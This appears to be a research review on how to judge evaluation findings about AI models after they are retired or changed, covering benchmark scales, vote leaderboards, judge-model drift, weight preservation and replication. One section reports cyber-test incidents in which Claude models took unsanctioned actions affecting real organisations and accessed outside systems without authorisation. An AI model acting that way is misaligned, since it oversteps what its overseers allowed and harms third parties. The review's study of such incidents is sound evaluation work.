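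The scale can also be uneven. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks hardly become more difficult for AI models as human completion time rises from 2 to 30 minutes, but that difficulty rises steadily outside that range. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The old horizons of both GPT-4 versions were between 2 and 30 minutes. This may partly explain why their estimates fell so far, since a small change in success rates in that range can change the estimated horizon a lot.

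An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor changes the individual horizons but leaves their growth rate unchanged. ErnestScribbler varied how human completion times were treated and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, while a consistent error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR's new tasks did change the growth rate, because they lowered the weaker models' estimates and raised the stronger ones'.

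Percentage-point scores are also harder to compare near 0% and 100%. A model that scored 97% on an old test cannot gain six points on an easier one, and the same limit applies to any bridge model close to the top. Bridge models that score well away from 0% and 100% on both versions are better choices.

Comparing a retired model with newer ones becomes harder as tests get longer and more difficult. METR changed its tasks again in November 2026, in an update by Kinniment and colleagues. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the additions include more open-ended tasks and some that would take humans far longer than those in the original suite. A model from 2023 would probably fail nearly all the longest tasks, so running it on them would give little information. An evaluator would have to link the old model to the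 newest suite through models of intermediate strength, and each link adds error. If two links each have a standard error of 2 points and their errors are independent, the combined standard error is 2.8 points.

### Models removed from a voting leaderboard

Rankings based on users' votes have no fixed set of tasks. On the site originally called Chatbot Arena, then LMArena and now Arena, a visitor writes a prompt, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site calculates ratings with the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each model i a strength πᵢ and sets the probability that i beats j at

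P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

The site can use this formula to rank two models that were never compared directly, based on their results against shared opponents. In principle, a retired model therefore stays comparable with models released years later. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues that removing models can break two conditions for such rankings: the mix of prompts has to stay the same, and a chain of comparisons has to connect all the models.

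The mix of prompts changed. Russian prompts, for example, rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. To see how this could affect a ranking, the paper simulated 2,000 votes among four models, A to D, on two types of prompt. B had a 90% chance of beating D on the first type but only a 20% chance on the second. Most of the first 1,000 votes were on the first type, and the mix then moved towards the second.

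If prompts were split evenly between the types, B would beat D only 55% of the time. When the simulation removed D after the first 1,000 votes, D's record consisted mostly of comparisons that favoured B. In the final ranking, A and D were lower, and B and C higher, than when all four models were present throughout. A's fall shows that removing one model can also distort the positions of those that remain.

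A separate simulation used seven models with known strengths. When any two models could be compared, the calculated ranking matched the true one. When each model could be compared with only a few others, the calculated ranking misplaced four of the seven. If no comparisons connect two groups of models, or one group wins every comparison with the other, the Bradley–Terry model has no unique, finite solution.

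The authors found 47 models that Chatbot Arena listed as deprecated and another 205 that it had almost stopped sampling without announcing it. They did not measure how much these removals changed the real leaderboard. They also chose the win rates in their simulation, and it is probably unusual for a model's chance of beating a rival to rise from 10% to 80% when the type of prompt changes.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena disputed several of the paper's other claims, especially about how much companies gain from testing models privately before release. It did not dispute the removal simulations, and it promised to mark retired models clearly. In a policy published in May, LMArena (2025) said it would keep a public list of models retired from 15 June.

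Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) explains that in July 2025 the site began to give more weight to pairings with few votes, partly because it could not collect new votes for deprecated models. It also explains that battles against models no longer shown still count towards the ratings. Keeping those battles helps connect old models with new ones. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the weighting keeps the scores unbiased however often the site samples each model.

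Weighting can correct for uneven numbers of votes, but it cannot show how a retired model would have answered prompts it never received, and the mix of prompts is still changing. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from battles that it inserts into ongoing chats. These battles tend to involve longer, harder prompts and more coding. Arena planned to include earlier votes of this kind, starting from March, but models retired before then have none.

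If a site has released its votes, a reader can compare a retired model with a current one by recalculating the ratings from votes on one type of prompt. Votes can also be limited by date. On 12 July 2026, Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards, the day Anthropic restored access. Arena did not give a reason, but the change kept votes from before the model's suspension out of those scores.

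### When the scorer changes

Scores can become incomparable even when the tasks and the models' answers stay the same. An early example is HELM, a benchmark that adds new models over time. It used the Perspective API to measure how often models produced toxic text, but the API is a hosted service that its operator retrains, sometimes without telling users. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the saved answers of HELM's 37 models with the version of the API available in April 2023.

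HELM had existed for only about six months when the share of answers rated as toxic changed for 13 models and 24 models changed rank. At least 11 models therefore changed rank only because other models' shares changed. The share for OpenAI's text-curie-001 fell from 10.7% to 9.0%, which moved it from 35th place to 23rd.

Copying baseline results from earlier papers causes the same problem. UDDIA, a method for making models less toxic, had been compared with figures from an older study. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the saved texts with one version of the service, UDDIA's measured toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%, but UDDIA did worse relative to the other methods than it had in the published comparison.

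They recommend that benchmark maintainers keep a control set of texts and rescore it whenever a model is added. If the control scores change, the maintainers should rescore every earlier model and mark or remove any results they cannot update.

**Replaced judge models.** Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had an older and a newer version of the same judge model score the same machine learning research proposals. The table gives the average shift in scores, in standard deviations (SD), and the share of the top 30% of proposals that changed. Rerunning the same version also changes some of the top 30%, so the last column shows how much more it changed with the new version.

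| Judge replaced | Average shift | Top 30% that changed | Increase over rerunning the same judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 0.33 SD more lenient | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | 0.11 SD stricter | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.45 SD more lenient | 59% | 14 points |

Gemma had the smallest average shift but the largest extra change in the selection. The new version was 0.80 SD stricter on the weakest third of the proposals and 0.43 SD more lenient on the strongest third, so the two effects largely cancelled in the average. A constant adjustment could not correct for this. The new Mistral judge gave 93% of proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific explanation for each.

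Zhang and Yang propose a trial of about 200 judge calls on a varied set of examples before switching judges. If the new judge gives most examples the same score, the evaluator should not use it. If it reorders the examples more than a rerun of the old judge would, she should rescore all the saved answers with the new judge or keep using the old judge. If only the average has moved, she can adjust the scores. Zhang and Yang set the thresholds after seeing some of their data. A judge can also fail on one kind of text but not another. The new Mistral judge, for example, worked properly on code reviews.

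A later run of the trial used a hosted judge. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 SD stricter than GPT-5.4 on the 48 trial proposals and 0.73 SD stricter on the larger pool. Disagreement about which proposals passed a cutoff fell from 33% to 19% when the scores were adjusted.

A new judge does not always change the conclusions. *MCPVerse* (2025), a test of how models use tools, reports that scores changed slightly when GPT-4o judged the answers instead of QwQ-32B, but the ranking stayed consistent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found no significant difference in accuracy between successive versions of MiniMax judges. However, the newest version changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers were swapped, so an evaluator should also check that both judges see the answers in the same order.

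Some evaluators replace a simple scorer with a judge model. In October 2026, Arena stopped using fixed rules to detect when an AI agent's commands had failed, because the rules sometimes flagged correct tests and missed hidden errors. A judge model now detects these failures, and Arena also revised how it calculates the score. Many models' scores changed, and Arena said it would publish past scores recalculated with the new method.

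Some tests report how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of a fixed baseline. *The Leaderboard Illusion* used such a test, with a 2024 version of GPT-4o as the judge and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the baseline. Evaluators can reuse the baseline's saved answers while the prompts stay the same, and they can generate answers to new prompts because Llama's weights are public. The judge is the greater risk to reproducibility, because OpenAI is about to retire GPT-4o. An evaluator who wants to continue the series of results should have GPT-4o and its successor judge the same pairs of answers before GPT-4o is retired.

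If the baseline has to change, she can compare the old and new baselines directly while both are available. Suppose M beat the old baseline 60% of the time (odds of 1.5), and the new baseline beats the old one 70% of the time (odds of 2.33). Under the Bradley–Terry model, M's odds against the new baseline are 1.5 / 2.33 = 0.64, a win rate of about 39%. This could be wrong if M does especially well on prompts that the new baseline handles badly. If M's answers were saved, she can have the judge compare them with the new baseline's answers to the same prompts instead of estimating the win rate.

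## Running the study again

When saved records are not enough, the best option is to repeat the study on the original model, if the provider will restore access to it. If the developer published the weights, a researcher can run them on another host. Otherwise she has to use a different model, and the new study then tests a different claim.

### Regaining access to the original model

A provider that stops serving a model may still have the weights. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, from November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models it puts to significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic lists the loss of research on past models among the downsides of retiring them, and says keeping the weights will allow it to make past models available again. Zvi Mowshowitz, who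 writes a newsletter on AI, commented in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs.

Keeping the weights does not give outsiders access to the model. Anthropic says only that it is exploring whether to keep some models public after retirement. The main model it has kept available so far is Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic says it intends to grant developers' requests for access "liberally", but it makes no such commitment for other models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, should still exist under Anthropic's promise to keep weights, but outsiders can no longer query it through Anthropic's own interface.

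The promise may not cover every model that evaluators have tested. METR's March 2026 results for Claude Mythos Preview, for example, came from an early checkpoint that was not public and may not have been in significant internal use. The promise also mentions only weights. To rebuild Claude Fable 5 as it was on 10 June 2026, Anthropic would need both the model and the safety classifier used with it then.

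OpenAI's arrangements for Codex in 2023 and for dedicated capacity today are less formal, and neither gives readers the right to check a published result. Google's redirect of Gemini 2.5 Pro does not help them either, because it sends requests to a newer model.

*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a study of fairness audits, examined providers' documents and found no contract that guaranteed a stable model or a notice period. Providers could change their stated notice periods at any time, and in both cases the study could check, they had not kept to them. Researchers should therefore ask for access in writing before a provider retires a model, and finish important reruns while it is still available.

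### Cost, security and misuse

Johnson and Obradovich (2024), in *New methods for deprecating artificial intelligence systems will preserve history*, call on developers and policymakers to devise better ways of retiring commercial models. They accept that developers have a reasonable interest in restricting access to outdated models, but want this balanced against the value of preserving the technology and letting research across versions continue. Sarkar recounts that OpenAI withdrew text-davinci-003 after Johnson and Obradovich had used it in a published study. Readers could still inspect the study's data and code, but nobody could send its prompts to the model again.

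The usual objection to keeping models publicly available is cost. Anthropic says the cost and complexity of doing so grow roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. This is probably partly because a provider has to reserve computers for a model even when few people use it.

Commenters on a forum copy of Mowshowitz's post disagreed about whether occasional access would be cheaper, though neither side gave figures. One expected that restarting old models from time to time would incur most of the costs of running them continuously. Another replied that most of the cost comes from serving millions of users, so a monthly run would need negligible computing power unless the old software proved difficult to reinstall. Researchers need far fewer requests than customers do. Repeating the invoice study takes 200, and a provider could handle many such studies by reopening a retired model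 for one announced week a year.

Security is a stronger objection to handing over weights than to reopening an endpoint. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the provider's filters, and a competitor could study it. If the provider hosts the model, it can keep the weights on its servers and limit what each researcher does.

The risk of misuse is harder to dismiss. An old model may have weaknesses that its successors lack, and the provider would have to maintain safeguards for it. The provider could vet applicants, as Anthropic does for Opus 3, but it would then decide who may check findings about its own product. An outside body could choose the researchers instead, while the provider kept control of the weights and set security rules. Limited access on those terms seems a reasonable compromise for most retired models. A model that the provider withdrew because it was dangerous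 would need stricter rules.

### Moving open weights to another host

Researchers with their own copy of a model's published weights do not need the developer's permission to repeat a study. For this reason, *The benefits of open-source AI* (Blankvoort, 2026) argues for using open models wherever possible. Many researchers already use them. Dong and colleagues found at least one open-weight language model in 22,883 language-processing papers, or 53.6% of those from the era of large language models.

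Most of these models are small enough to run without a large data centre. The median size in those papers was 8 billion weights. At the common precision of two bytes per weight, a model of that size takes up about 16 gigabytes and fits on one good graphics card. A model with 70 billion weights, the most popular large size, takes up about 140 gigabytes and usually needs several cards.

Wolfrath and colleagues treated open-weight models as having no retirement date. That is a fair assumption about the weights, but many researchers use open models through a hosting company, which can close its endpoints. Sarkar ranked eight open models through a single commercial host, measuring them between 30 May and 11 June 2026. The host withdrew four of the eight on 15 July, and when he queried those four on 17 August, it returned an error message with the retirement date. Of the 15 models he named in the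 study, ten were no longer available.

The four models were gemma3:12b, ministral-3:8b, minimax-m2.1 and qwen3-coder-next. Sarkar concluded that nobody could run the study as specified, because the specification included that host. Someone could still download the weights and repeat the test elsewhere, but this would restore only part of the original system.

| Part of the system | On the new host |
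|---|---|
| Weights | The same, if the first host served the published version |
| Numerical precision | The same only if the first host disclosed it |
| System prompt and message format | The same only if someone recorded them |
| Filters | Unknown, unless the first host documented them |
| Speed and time limits | Probably different |

Sarkar could not verify that the first host served the weights it advertised. A large difference on the new host could therefore mean that the old endpoint was running an altered copy, as Gao and colleagues' identity tests suggested for some Llama endpoints. Reference answers saved from the old endpoint would help detect this before the main test.

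A slow model can also be mistaken for an inaccessible one. An earlier version of Sarkar's study reported that models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu were inaccessible for structural reasons. The DeepSeek model had never returned a usable answer in 27 logged attempts. Sarkar later noticed that his software cut off any request that took longer than 60 seconds and recorded a connection failure. Models that reason at length before answering can easily exceed that limit.

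He withdrew the claim but could not confirm the cause, because the host had retired the DeepSeek model. Running its weights elsewhere could show whether the model can do the task, but not how long the old endpoint took.

Sarkar had saved 293 raw outputs, so he could still run some checks without the endpoints. Many of the prompts had labels marking the rules and conditions the models had to list. He compared the saved lists with the labels and found that the models had recovered 86% of the labelled items on average. About one in five of the items they presented as copied from the prompt matched no label. He writes that half the paper would be unfalsifiable without the raw outputs.

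### Why the same weights can give different answers

Even a perfect copy of a model may not repeat its old answers word for word. At temperature zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score, but computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of a calculation can change the scores.

Many hosts store numbers in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, in which the numbers just above 100 are 0.5 apart. Suppose a computer adds 100, 0.2 and 0.2, rounding each result to this format. If it starts with 100 + 0.2, the result rounds to 100, and adding the other 0.2 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100.5. With 32-bit numbers, the gap near 100 is less than 0.00001, so the errors are much smaller but do not disappear.

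The order of additions can depend on the batch, the group of requests that a host processes together to save money. The software may split the sums one way for a batch of four requests and another way for a batch of 30, so a model's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service at the time. A different chip or a new version of the serving software can also change the answer.

The most likely token usually leads by enough that rounding errors don't affect the model's choice. When two tokens are almost tied, an error can reverse their order, and the model then continues from a different token. Suppose this happens at one token in 1,000. An answer of 50 tokens would stay the same 95% of the time, one of 500 tokens 61%, and one of 5,000 tokens less than 1%. The outputs of models that write long chains of reasoning are therefore especially hard to reproduce exactly.

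In 2026, Sarkar measured how much the answers of hosted open models vary when a prompt is repeated. He sent the same prompt to the same model two to five times, with caching switched off so that the host could not return a stored answer. Every run listed the same items in only 35 of 127 combinations of model and prompt (28%). In a second test on 19 real instruction files without labels, two runs found the same number of items in only 100 of 508 comparisons.

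These figures combine the effects of rounding, batching and any random sampling the host used, and Sarkar could not rule out unannounced changes to the models. They show roughly how much the results varied in total, but not how much each cause contributed.

A researcher who moves a study to a new host should therefore compare scores over several runs instead of looking for identical text. If M's weights were public and five new runs of the invoice test gave scores between 63% and 67%, the original 65% would look sound even if many individual answers had changed. On her own machine, she can reduce the variation by processing one request at a time and keeping the chip, software and numerical precision the same throughout. This takes longer, and her answers still may not match those from a host that used large batches.

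### Testing old findings on newer models

If neither the model nor its weights are available, researchers can only replicate the study on another model. It is best to start before the original model is withdrawn. *When LLM Architectures Meet Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection* (2026) follows up a study that used three GPT snapshots due for shutdown in 2026. The earlier study found that the models caught most of the flaws in smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) but also raised many false alarms.

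In the replication, the researchers first repeat the test with the same prompts, data and measures to see whether the published result is stable, then run it on models from other families. If the exact repeat succeeds and the other families behave differently, the researchers know that the original result was reproducible but did not generalise. If they had waited until the snapshots were gone, they could have run the test only on the other families.

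Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, tested how well published findings apply to newer models on a much larger scale. They took 50 widely cited findings about language models and ran the same test for each on a panel of 20 recent models from eight developers. The models were released between July 2024 and September 2026 and included open and closed ones.

They express each result as a relative effect size, e, which is 1 if the effect is as strong as in the original paper and 0 if it has disappeared. One of the findings, from a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder, is that 55% of the citations ChatGPT supplied for short literature reviews were fake. If e is the new rate divided by the old one, a model that invents 11% of its citations has an e of 0.2.

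For each finding, Queen and Zou fit a trend line to the effect by model release date and read off its value for 30 September 2026. They call a finding expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remains. Suppose one finding's line falls steadily from 0.8 of the original effect at the end of September 2024 to 0 two years later. It crosses 0.2 at the end of March 2026, so if the paper came out at the end of December 2024, the finding lasted 15 months. Because expiry is judged from the trend line, a finding can expire while some individual models still show a strong effect.

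| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Miscounting letters, inventing citations, abandoning a correct answer when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | Social biases, judges' preference for longer answers, susceptibility to jailbreaks |
| Persists | 8 (16%) | Mostly preferences and judgements |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Judges favouring their own answers, praise that follows the user's preference, uneven "random" numbers |

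Most of the expired findings describe failures of ability that newer models do not show. Five of the nine findings about reasoning expired, as did six of the eleven about deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). In the one finding that reversed, models had preferred abstracts written by AI, but the trend now points the other way. Some of the weakened findings may reflect how the models work. One example is the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that A is B fails to infer that B is A.

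Findings about tastes and judgements lasted better, perhaps because developers have no agreed correct answer to train towards. *Auditing a Moving Target* found a similar pattern in how models assess venture pitches. All sixteen tests of a model, across thirteen months and five providers, showed a premium for elite education. Of the four models in the original audit, two had been retired and a third was no longer available by the same route, so an audit certificate for any of those three would have been of little use.

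By September 2026, 44% of the claims had expired, and Gubailovsky (2026), in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, reports that these took about 16 months to expire on average. The shortest-lived, a tendency to reason too long about simple arithmetic, lasted six weeks. A stereotyped description of Black women as "resilient" lasted more than three years. Two years after publication, about 60% of the reported flaws were still noticeable in new models. Some accounts make the decline sound faster than it was. In a blog post also called *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (2026), Turner writes that most of the claims are no longer true after a few months.

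The 44% figure may not hold for research on language models in general. Queen and Zou chose widely cited findings, and developers are more likely to fix well-known failures. Many papers also report abilities rather than failures, and newer models may well keep those abilities.

### When a failed repeat counts against the old result

Queen and Zou found that recent models, such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, rarely invent citations. This does not show whether Walters and Wilder were right that ChatGPT often did so in 2023, when it ran on GPT-3.5. Developers may have lowered the rate in the three years since, or it may always have been low and Walters and Wilder made a mistake.

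The table shows how much a failed repeat should change a reader's mind if she initially thinks an old finding is as likely to be right as wrong. The percentages in the middle columns are invented for illustration.

| Model used for the repeat | Chance of failure if the finding was right | Chance of failure if it was wrong | Probability it was right, after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much newer model | 90% | 95% | 49% |
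| Other models from the same period | 30% | 95% | 24% |
| Original model | 5% | 95% | 5% |

A failure to reproduce a flaw on a much newer model barely changes the probability that the original study was right, because the repeat was likely to fail whether the study was right or wrong. If the flaw were one that developers rarely fix, new models would usually still have it, and a failed repeat would be better evidence that the original study was wrong.

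Readers can use saved outputs to refute a result without running the study again. If Walters and Wilder's records include every citation, a reader can look each one up. If half of the works counted as fake exist, the 55% figure is wrong, however well GPT-6.1 Sol does. The count was right if all of them are fake, although ChatGPT might have produced a different share of fake citations on another day.

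Rerunning the study on the original weights is the most direct way to check whether the model behaves the same way again. The result can still be misleading if the researcher uses different prompts or settings, so she should first confirm that she has rebuilt the original setup.

When the original model is gone, researchers can often run the study on other models from the same period, though this is a weaker test. Several open-weight models from 2023 can still be downloaded. If they also invented many citations when given the same instructions, the claim about GPT-3.5 would be more plausible. If none of them did, GPT-3.5 might still have been an exception. Testing several models of similar age and ability is therefore better than testing one.

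A failed repeat does refute a claim that was too broad. Turner describes an April 2026 paper that reported that doctoral students consistently outperformed generative AI on certain exam questions. The paper tested only GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and acknowledged this limitation. If a current model beats the students on the same questions, the result for GPT-4o still holds, but the claim about generative AI in general is no longer true. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) similarly warns against wording such as "Large language models achieve 68%", which turns one past result into a claim about models that keep changing.

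An evaluator can make later repeats easier to interpret by including an open-weight model in the original study. Suppose she runs one called P on the 200 invoices alongside M, records a score of 52% for P, and keeps a copy of its weights. Years later, a researcher repeats the test with P and the newer model N. If P scores 53% and N scores 91%, the setup is probably close to the original, and N is better than P at these invoices. If P now scores 70%, something in the setup, such as the scorer or the prompts, has changed, and the researcher should find the cause before comparing N with M.

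## How much weight to give the findings

When readers can no longer query a model, how much they should trust an evaluation of it depends on what the evaluators claim. A week of testing can show that a model once deleted a file against instructions, but it can hardly show that the model never does so. The table sorts claims by the evidence they need.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Effect of a short window | Effect of later retirement |
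|---|---|---|---|
| The behaviour occurred | One well-documented run | Small | Small, if the transcript survives |
| It occurs at a certain rate | A representative sample of tasks and runs | Moderate: few tasks, possibly in an unusual week | Moderate: no new tasks or settings |
| It is absent | Many varied tests and reliable detection | Severe | Severe: nobody can search further |
| One model outranks another | The same tasks and similar effort for both | Moderate: less time to elicit the new model | Moderate: no comparison on new tasks |
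| A trend exists | Several models on one scale | Small, except for the newest model | Moderate: old models cannot take a revised test |
| Models in general behave this way | Many models from different developers | Small | Small: anyone can test current models |

### Occurrences, rates and absences

In one of AISI's cyber tests, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. To reject this finding, a reader would have to doubt the transcripts or that Mythos 5 produced them. A repeat test that found no such actions would not refute it, because the finding is about what happened in those nine runs. The same model might behave perfectly in a repeat now that AISI no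 longer enables internet access as standard in such tests.

Why something happened is much harder to establish. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cyber evaluations. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) lists a critic's complaints about the company, including a letter to Congress that called such incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked the letter back. An evaluator with access to the models could test the two explanations by telling them that the network was real and seeing whether they still broke in. One of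 the four cases involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, so testing the released model might not establish the cause in that case.

The AISI result also includes a rate, which is weaker evidence. The rate was nine of 43 runs, or 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 35% if the runs were independent. The tested model had internet access and lacked the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models, so the rate is a poor guide to how often Fable 5 does such things for ordinary customers.

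A short access window weakens a claim that a behavior is absent, because the evaluator can run fewer kinds of test and has less time to read the results. Even a developer with all its own records can miss cases. Anthropic found three of its four incidents in July 2026, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it noticed another set with internet access that its search had missed, and this set contained the fourth incident.

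Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. That is reassuring, but four cases are too few to test the search well. A search that catches only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 20. Anthropic also knew about the four when it broadened the search, which made finding them an easier test.

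Evaluators can allow for missed cases when they calculate an upper limit. If reviewers recognise a fraction d of the cases that occur, the limit from n independent clean runs is about

3 / (n × d)

If reviewers find no cases in 300 runs, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1% with perfect detection, or 2% if reviewers catch only half the cases. To estimate d, the share of cases reviewers catch, a team can hide invented cases among the transcripts and count how many its reviewers notice. After the model is retired, the team can search the saved transcripts again but cannot try new prompts.

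### Rankings, trends and general claims

A ranking of two models can be fairly secure after a few days if the evaluator runs both on the same tasks. The main risk is unequal effort. Suppose she has spent months tuning a scaffold for an older model, L, but has only a week with a newer one, M. If M loses, the lack of tuning may be the reason, but a win is more convincing because M had less tuning. If either model is later retired, the ranking still holds for those tasks, but nobody can extend it to new ones.

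A trend fitted to many models usually depends less on any one test. Suppose five models came out a year apart and their time horizons doubled twice a year. If an evaluator overestimates the middle model's horizon by a factor of two, the slope of the fitted line stays the same. The same error for the newest model raises the estimated growth rate from 2 to 2.2 doublings a year. Models tested in a short window before release are always the newest, so errors in their results change the slope most.

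Errors that grow with task difficulty can also distort a trend. ErnestScribbler found METR's doubling time otherwise robust but could not test whether METR had more skilled people attempt the harder tasks. If so, the human times for those tasks would be too short compared with the times for easy tasks, so the strongest models' horizons would be too low and the true trend would be steeper than the measured one. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

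The weight of a claim about models in general depends mostly on how many different models the researchers tested. Dong and colleagues warn that much of what the field knows about language models is knowledge about OpenAI's products. Across thousands of studies, researchers can mistake features of those products, such as cultural bias and safety filtering, for features of all models. Twenty papers on GPT-4 are therefore closer to one observation than to twenty. A model's retirement matters least for general claims, because a reader can test them on any current model.

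### Old data about a new model

A reader may doubt an old result because she thinks the measurement was poor or that the result no longer applies to current models. These doubts need different treatment. If the scorer rejected correct answers, she should correct the score from the saved records. If the score was right but the model has been retired, she has to decide how much she can infer from that score about the newer model she wants to use.

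Clinical statisticians have a similar problem when they want to use an old trial to help analyse a new one. One method is the power prior, which raises the likelihood of the old data to a power, a, between 0 and 1. The likelihood measures how well each possible success rate explains the data. For 30 successes in 100 runs, the likelihood of a success rate θ is proportional to

θ³⁰ × (1 − θ)⁷⁰

With a power of 0.2, the exponents become 6 and 14, as if the old study had recorded 6 successes in 20 runs. If the reader starts by considering every rate from 0 to 1 equally plausible (a uniform prior), her estimate has a mean of 7/22, or about 0.32, and a standard deviation of about 0.10. At full weight, the mean is 0.30 and the standard deviation 0.05. Discounting the data raises the mean slightly because it gives more influence to the uniform prior, which is centred on 0.5.

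The conclusion can depend on the choice of power. Suppose she also runs the newer model, N, 20 times and sees 12 successes. The table combines these results with the old data at different powers.

| Power given to the old data | Mean estimate for N | Standard deviation | Probability that N succeeds more than half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignored) | 0.59 | 0.10 | 81% |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 27% |
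| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.06 | 3% |
| 1 (full weight) | 0.35 | 0.04 | Under 0.1% |

The power is a judgement about how similar the two models are, and it cannot be calculated from the old data alone. Statisticians can try to estimate it from how well the old and new results agree, but a single old study provides little information for this. The reader should therefore repeat the calculation with several powers and publish all the results. She might choose a higher power if N is a minor update of the old model, and a lower one if the finding is that the old model could not do something, since Queen and Zou found that such findings expire most often.

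Discounting old data widens the uncertainty but does not account for progress. If newer models are usually better at the task, 30% is probably too low for N, and a power of 0.2 still leaves the old data centred on 30%. The reader would also need to shift the estimate, for example by using results from bridge models. Discounting does not correct a bad measurement either. If the true count was 40 successes in 100 rather than 30, a power of 0.2 leaves the old data centred on the wrong figure, with more uncertainty around it.

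Readers don't need to give a finding less weight because it is old if their question is about the retired model itself. A historian who wants to know what M could do in March should give a sound test from March its full weight.

### Whether closed models are fit for research

Some researchers think closed models should have little place in science, even while they are still available. In 2023 Anna Rogers argued that researchers should not treat them as a universal baseline, a standard model with which every new paper compares its results. BERT, a language model from 2018, had long filled that role. Willison, in *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines*, quotes her claim that closed models "cannot be meaningfully studied" and her proposed rule that a model must be open and reasonably reproducible before anyone can require it as a baseline.

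The rule is easier to defend than the claim. Nobody can run a retired model on a new test set, so a required comparison with it is impossible. ACL Rolling Review, a peer-review system for language-processing papers, has partly adopted the idea. It advises reviewers not to ask for closed models as baselines, as Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) note in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* Dong and colleagues want reviewers to justify any request for a larger or paid model by showing that the paper's claim cannot be judged without it.

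Michaelov and colleagues give three reasons for avoiding closed models in most research.

- **Versioning.** Old answers are informative about future ones only if the name still refers to the same system. A provider could largely solve this by letting users choose an exact version, keeping old versions available for a reasonable period and giving trustworthy assurances about both. Michaelov and colleagues know of no provider that does all of this.
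- **Credit assignment.** A closed system may contain hidden instructions, filters or search tools, so researchers cannot tell which part caused a behaviour. A model with a calculator, for example, may be good at arithmetic only because of the calculator.
- **Restricted information.** Some questions need more than the text of an answer. In one test, Marissa has forgotten her pillow on a camping trip and fills an old sweater with something instead. Researchers want to know whether the model gives "leaves" a higher probability than "water", but a typical closed model shows only the word it picked.

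They conclude that a closed model is enough to prove that some system can do a task, or to produce a solution that others can verify, such as a mathematical proof. In principle, a closed model could also support evaluations, but only if someone first solved the versioning problem, and comparisons, but only if someone also solved the credit assignment problem. It cannot support research on a model's internal mechanisms.

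Dong and colleagues defend the use of a new closed model in a paper that probes a newly released system, because the model is then the object of study and not a design choice. The problem comes later, when the model is gone but the paper's claims remain. Michaelov and colleagues partly agree, since they accept research on deployed products when it examines how AI affects people and what harm it does. Much of the remaining disagreement is about what a study is meant to predict. Michaelov and colleagues restrict their analysis to research whose conclusions should extend to future behaviour. "This snapshot passed 60% of these tasks in March" can be a sound statement about a closed model even if "GPT-4 passes 60% of these tasks" is not.

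Closed models can be meaningfully studied when the finding is that something occurred. AISI's nine runs with Mythos 5 matter because they involved that particular model, and an open-weight model could not have replaced it.

The objections to rates and rankings are reasonable, but evaluators can partly address them. If they use a dated snapshot and the reference answers from the first and last days match, that is fairly good evidence that the system stayed the same during the access window. Knowing which component produced a result matters less if the claim is about the whole product, as with Vals AI's score for Fable 5 with its fallback.

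Dong and colleagues' defence does not support a claim that a model lacks a behaviour. A hidden filter could have blocked the behaviour during the test, and the provider could change that filter the next day. The model may well be the right one to study, but that does not make a failure to observe the behaviour any stronger as evidence that the model lacks it.

Excluding closed models would weaken research on trends. METR's time horizon trend, for example, would lose GPT-4, o3 and every Claude model, leaving a less capable group of systems. However, a study of GPT-4 alone can't support claims about models in general, so researchers who want to make such claims should include several open-weight models.

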